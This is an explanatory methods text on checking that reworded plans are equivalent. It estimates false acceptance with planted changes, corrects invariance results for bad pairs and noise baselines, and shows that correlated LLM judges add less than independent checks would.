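| Relation | Same executions: every run that complies with one text complies with the other. Neither text states a purpose, so there is none to compare |
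| Assumptions | "The valve" is valve A, and each step happens once. Nothing about the pipe network |
| Readings | "600" is the number of households on the line. "Otherwise" and "unless the test passes" cover every result except a pass, including an inconclusive one. "Notify" can mean sending notices or making sure they arrive, as long as it means the same in both texts |
| Method | A person translated each text into steps and ordering constraints, then compared the transitive closures for a pass and for any other result |
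| Trusted | The translator, and the proof that equal closures permit the same sequences. No judge model, prover or template |
| Left to the reader | Rearranging clauses; no arithmetic and no outside facts |
| Not claimed | Information equivalence. The reordered version mentions the trucks before the reopening, which may suggest that its writer expects the test to fail |
| Error rate | The procedure accepted none of 300 planted changes of six listed kinds, so its false acceptance rate for that mix is below about 1%, with 95% confidence |

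If a judge model makes the comparison, the method entry needs more detail. The "Judge Card" that Weng and colleagues propose for safety judges lists the output format, the rule for parsing replies, the number of repeat runs, the exact model version and the date. Of the four smaller judges they tested, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one safety policy and the most sensitive under another. An error rate measured on short repair plans may likewise be wrong for emergency procedures.

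It is easy to omit things from a certificate's entry for what must be trusted. *RPX* (2026), which certifies reformulations of optimisation models, gives a good example of how to write this entry. Its guarantee covers only the relation between the two numerical models. Translation from ordinary language needs separate validation, and nobody has formally verified the program that accepts the certificates. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction for a single solver query, since a proof that the query has no solution doesn't show that the query means what its writer intended.

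A tester can shorten the list by separating the search for a proof from the check. In *Whiel* (2026), a system for verifying claims about programs, untrusted components look for an answer and Lean rechecks it. If the recheck fails, the system issues no certificate. The tester can likewise let any language model propose a chain of permitted rewording steps, as long as a separate program checks every step.

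The checking program also needs to be tested. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) reports a bug in the code that read a proof checker's output. The code looked for the word "VERIFIED", which also appears in the failure message "NOT VERIFIED". Genuine proofs never revealed the bug, because they all passed. The team found it by submitting a bogus proof, which the code accepted. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) also tests its checker on invalid certificates, on a larger scale. The checker, which shares no code with the program that generates the certificates, passed all 540 genuine certificates and rejected every certificate that deliberate corruption had made invalid.

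### Planting changes to measure false acceptance

Deliberate errors can also measure how often the whole procedure accepts a bad pair:

1. The tester starts with rewordings that are known to be correct and makes one change to each that alters the plan.
2. She writes down a difference witness for every change, to make sure that it does alter the plan.
3. She mixes the altered texts with unaltered ones and runs the full procedure on all of them.
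4. She counts how many altered texts it certifies.

A procedure that certifies none of 300 non-equivalent pairs may still have a false-acceptance rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false acceptances in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for 300 trials falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in *n* cases, with *n* above 30, use 3/*n* as a quick estimate of the 95% upper limit on its rate.

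| Planted changes | Accepted | 95% upper limit on the false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If the 300 changes consist of six kinds with 50 examples each, the 1% limit applies only to that mix. For any one kind, such as a dropped "only", the limit is 5.8%.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of change that the tester planted, and subtle changes can be harder to detect. Thomas and Thomas wrote a false counterpart to each of 50 theorems by making one small edit, such as dropping a condition or moving a boundary by one. The models judged 93% of these false statements correctly, compared with about 98% of blatant negations. A tester who planted only blatant negations would have estimated an error rate of about 2% instead of 7%.

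The unaltered texts in step 3 guard against a checker that rejects everything. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, compares each altered text directly with its original. It planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions, half of them one-digit slips and half conceptual errors, and counted a defect as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and did not flag the untouched copy. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) breaks down its results by type of fault and potential harm, and separates out faults that leave the final answer unchanged. A plan certificate needs a similar breakdown, because missing a change to the hospital check matters more than missing a change to the wording of the notices.

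#### What mutation testing suggests

Software engineers plant errors in programs to find out how good their tests are. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes this method, mutation testing, in which a tool applies fixed rules to make slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect. Engineers have to exclude from the count any mutants that behave exactly like the original, because no test could detect them. Plans that repeat an instruction have the same problem, because deleting one copy changes nothing. Step 2 removes such cases, since nobody can write a difference witness for them.

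Researchers disagree about how well mutants stand in for real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites earlier comparisons in which carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of whether tests would detect real faults, but also a newer study that concluded they may be a poor substitute. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites Papadakis and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults after controlling for the size of the test suite. One of the mutation scores in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* is 41%, or 26% if mutants that the tests never reach are included.

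For plans, the safest way to choose planted changes is to copy mistakes that people have found in real rewordings, such as an "if" that became "if and only if", and to add new kinds as they turn up. The certificate should also state which planted changes counted toward the result. If a filter for near-copies discards most of them before the judge reads them, the result reflects the filter more than the judge.

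### How many bad pairs get through

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of bad pairs that it accepts. The share of accepted pairs that are bad also depends on how often the generator writes a bad rewording. Thomas and Thomas found errors in 47% of the GPT-4o rewordings with changed connectives that they reviewed, and their audit flagged 3% of the groups in MathCheck. The table uses those two figures as the generators' error rates, with a hypothetical checker that accepts 5% of bad pairs and 90% of good ones.

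| Out of 10,000 candidate pairs | Generator wrong 47% of the time | Generator wrong 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pairs | 4,700 | 300 |
| Bad pairs accepted | 235 | 15 |
| Good pairs accepted | 4,770 | 8,730 |
| Bad pairs as a share of those accepted | 4.7% | 0.2% |

With the same checker, the share of bad pairs in the resulting set is therefore more than 20 times as high when the generator is poor. This comparison slightly favors the better generator, because its few errors may be harder to spot. If the checker missed half of them, bad pairs would make up 1.7% of the better generator's set.

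A tester who doesn't know the generator's error rate can estimate it from the share of pairs that the checker accepts. The method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. In the notation of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), θ is the true share of good pairs, *q*₁ the chance that the checker accepts a good pair, *q*₀ the chance that it rejects a bad one, and *p* the share that it accepts overall. Then *p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ), which gives

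θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

With the poor generator, the checker accepts 5,005 of the 10,000 pairs, so θ = (0.5005 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.53, and 47% of the candidates are bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval, for every rate that a judge model produces. Without the correction, a model that gets everything wrong would have a reported success rate of 30% if the judge passes 30% of wrong answers.

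*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the estimator to a task much like certification, in which GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, and the team used those rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that the rates are constant across the whole set, which is doubtful for plans if the calibration pairs are shorter than the rest.

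The estimator also becomes unreliable when the checker is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the estimator's variance grows as 1/*J*², where *J* is the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. If *J* were 0.2 instead of the 0.85 in the example above, the variance would be about 18 times as large. The correction can also fail when the checker reports no problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check that reported no defects in one batch of an AI agent's work. The corrected estimate was also zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

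### Correcting the result of an invariance test

Some bad pairs will remain, and the approver's reversals on them inflate or dilute the result. Let *e* be the share of bad pairs in the test, *r* the reversal rate on equivalent pairs and *d* the reversal rate on bad ones. Then

observed reversals = (1 − *e*)*r* + *e*·*d*, so *r* = (observed reversals − *e*·*d*) / (1 − *e*).

Suppose an approver reverses its verdict on 12% of pairs. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

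| Share of bad pairs (*e*) | *r* if *d* is 60% | *r* if *d* is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 2.2% to 13.3% |
| 4.7% | 9.6% | 7.7% to 12.6% |
| 0.2% | 11.9% | 11.8% to 12.0% |

The range in the last column comes from setting *d* to 100% and then to 0%. When one pair in ten is bad, a fairly steady approver or a rather erratic one could produce the same 12%. *d* hardly matters when two pairs in a thousand are bad, so improving the generator is usually more useful than estimating *d*.

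A tester who still wants to estimate *d* has to use planted changes that the checker accepted. The changes it rejected are probably easier to notice, so the approver would reverse their decision because of them more often.

Different approvers also need different values of *d*. Suppose two approvers each reverse on 12% of pairs, and 10% of the pairs are bad. A careful approver that notices most real changes might have a *d* of 80%, which makes its *r* 4.4%, while a careless one with a *d* of 20% has an *r* of 11.1%. If the tester uses a *d* of 50% for both, each gets an *r* of 7.8% and they look equally consistent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns of a similar effect when researchers correct scores for several models with one shared calibration, where the comparison can even have the wrong sign.

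Using the upper limit for *e* as a precaution can make the approver look better, because a larger *e* lowers *r* if the approver reverses more often on bad pairs than it does overall. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, caution that upper limits can backfire in this way when used in further calculations. Repeating the calculation with several plausible values of *e* is safer.

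#### Reversals that would have happened anyway

*r* still includes the approver's ordinary noise, so the tester also needs a baseline: how often the approver reverses when shown the identical text twice. If that happens on 4% of identical pairs (another illustrative figure), the excess over the baseline is 6.7 − 4 = 2.7 percentage points, much less than the original 12%.

A small excess takes many items to detect. If 5% of verdicts change on identical text, Weng and colleagues' formula gives about 185 items for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 5 percentage points, and about 477 for an excess of 3.

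The baseline varies greatly between approvers. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress on a task. The standard deviation of their scores averaged 0.09 over ten identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, so random variation explains little of the spread across paraphrases. People are much less consistent. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), participants chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries on two occasions and switched slightly more than 29% of the time, although the majority choice changed for only four pairs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that only 5 of 52 participants were perfectly consistent on repeated moral scenarios, and that participants were less stable on controversial ones. A human committee that reverses its decision on 12% of reworded plans may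 therefore not be sensitive to wording at all. The baseline has to use the same plans as the test, since close decisions are more likely to change by chance.

Some studies subtract a different baseline. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares reversals under three kinds of framing with reversals under plain paraphrases that keep the frame. The reversal rate under narration coloured by values was 21 points higher than under paraphrase, while the rate under vivid narration was no higher. Subtracting the paraphrase rate is a good way to isolate the effect of framing, but in a test of description invariance it would remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

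The definition of a reversal can matter even more than the baseline. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on risky decisions, with the odds worded as, for example, "80% chance of success" or "20% chance of not succeeding". The answer, which could be "yes", "no" or "uncertain", changed in 32.4% of cases but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. If an approver can also send a plan back for more information, the tester has to decide in advance whether a change from "approve" to "send back" counts as a reversal.

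### Why extra checks add less than expected

Suppose three checks each accept 5% of bad pairs. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same bad pair 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000. Now suppose that 2% of bad pairs contain a phrase that all three misread, and that each check misses about 3% of the others independently. Each check still has a 5% error rate, but together they accept 2% of bad pairs, 160 times as many as the multiplication predicts. (These figures are illustrative.)

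Judge models tend to make errors on the same items, so a panel of them provides much less information than the same number of independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ provide as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that is 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

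Choosing more varied judges helps only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the errors they shared. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

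Weng and colleagues are more optimistic about combining models. The sets of items on which their safety judges changed verdict overlapped by less than 20% for every pair of judges, and they take this as approximate independence. But overlap can be this low even when the judges' changes are correlated. If two judges each change their verdict on 10% of items independently, both change about 5% of the items that either one changes. An overlap of 20% would mean that they change the same item more than three times as often as independence predicts.

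Adding checks also removes more equivalent pairs, usually the most heavily reworded ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* treats its results as "conservative lower bounds" on instability, partly because of its strict filtering. That is reasonable with respect to the lost rewordings, but any non-equivalent pairs that pass the filters can raise the measured rate, so the result isn't strictly a lower bound.

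The tester can avoid guessing at correlations by running the planted changes through all the checks together and measuring what the combination accepts. A new check is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. For instance, fluent prose doesn't affect a program that compares ordering constraints, and a test that deletes one clause at a time can find an omission that three judge models miss.

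### Where human review adds most

People should first read the assumptions, the glossary and the formal version of the original plan, because every pair in the test depends on them. One wrong entry in any of these can invalidate hundreds of certificates, and the automatic comparisons won't reveal it. People should also read a random sample of accepted pairs to look for kinds of error that the checker misses.

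After the test, the most useful pairs to read are those on which the approver reversed its verdict. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 accepted pairs are bad, and the approver reverses on 60 of the bad pairs and 60 of the good ones. Reading those 120 pairs, 12% of the total, finds 60% of the bad ones. The other 880 pairs contain only 40 bad ones. If the tester then drops the 60 bad pairs found, the reversal rate is 60 out of 940, or 6.4%, close to the true rate of 6.7% among the 900 good pairs.

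Reviewers who know that the approver reversed its verdict on a pair may look harder for a difference between the texts that excuses the reversal. The tester should therefore mix in pairs with stable verdicts and hide which pairs are which. Whenever a reviewer says that a pair is not equivalent, the tester should also ask for a difference witness, which is a run that complies with one text and violates the other. A reversal should be excluded from the count only if someone can describe such a run.
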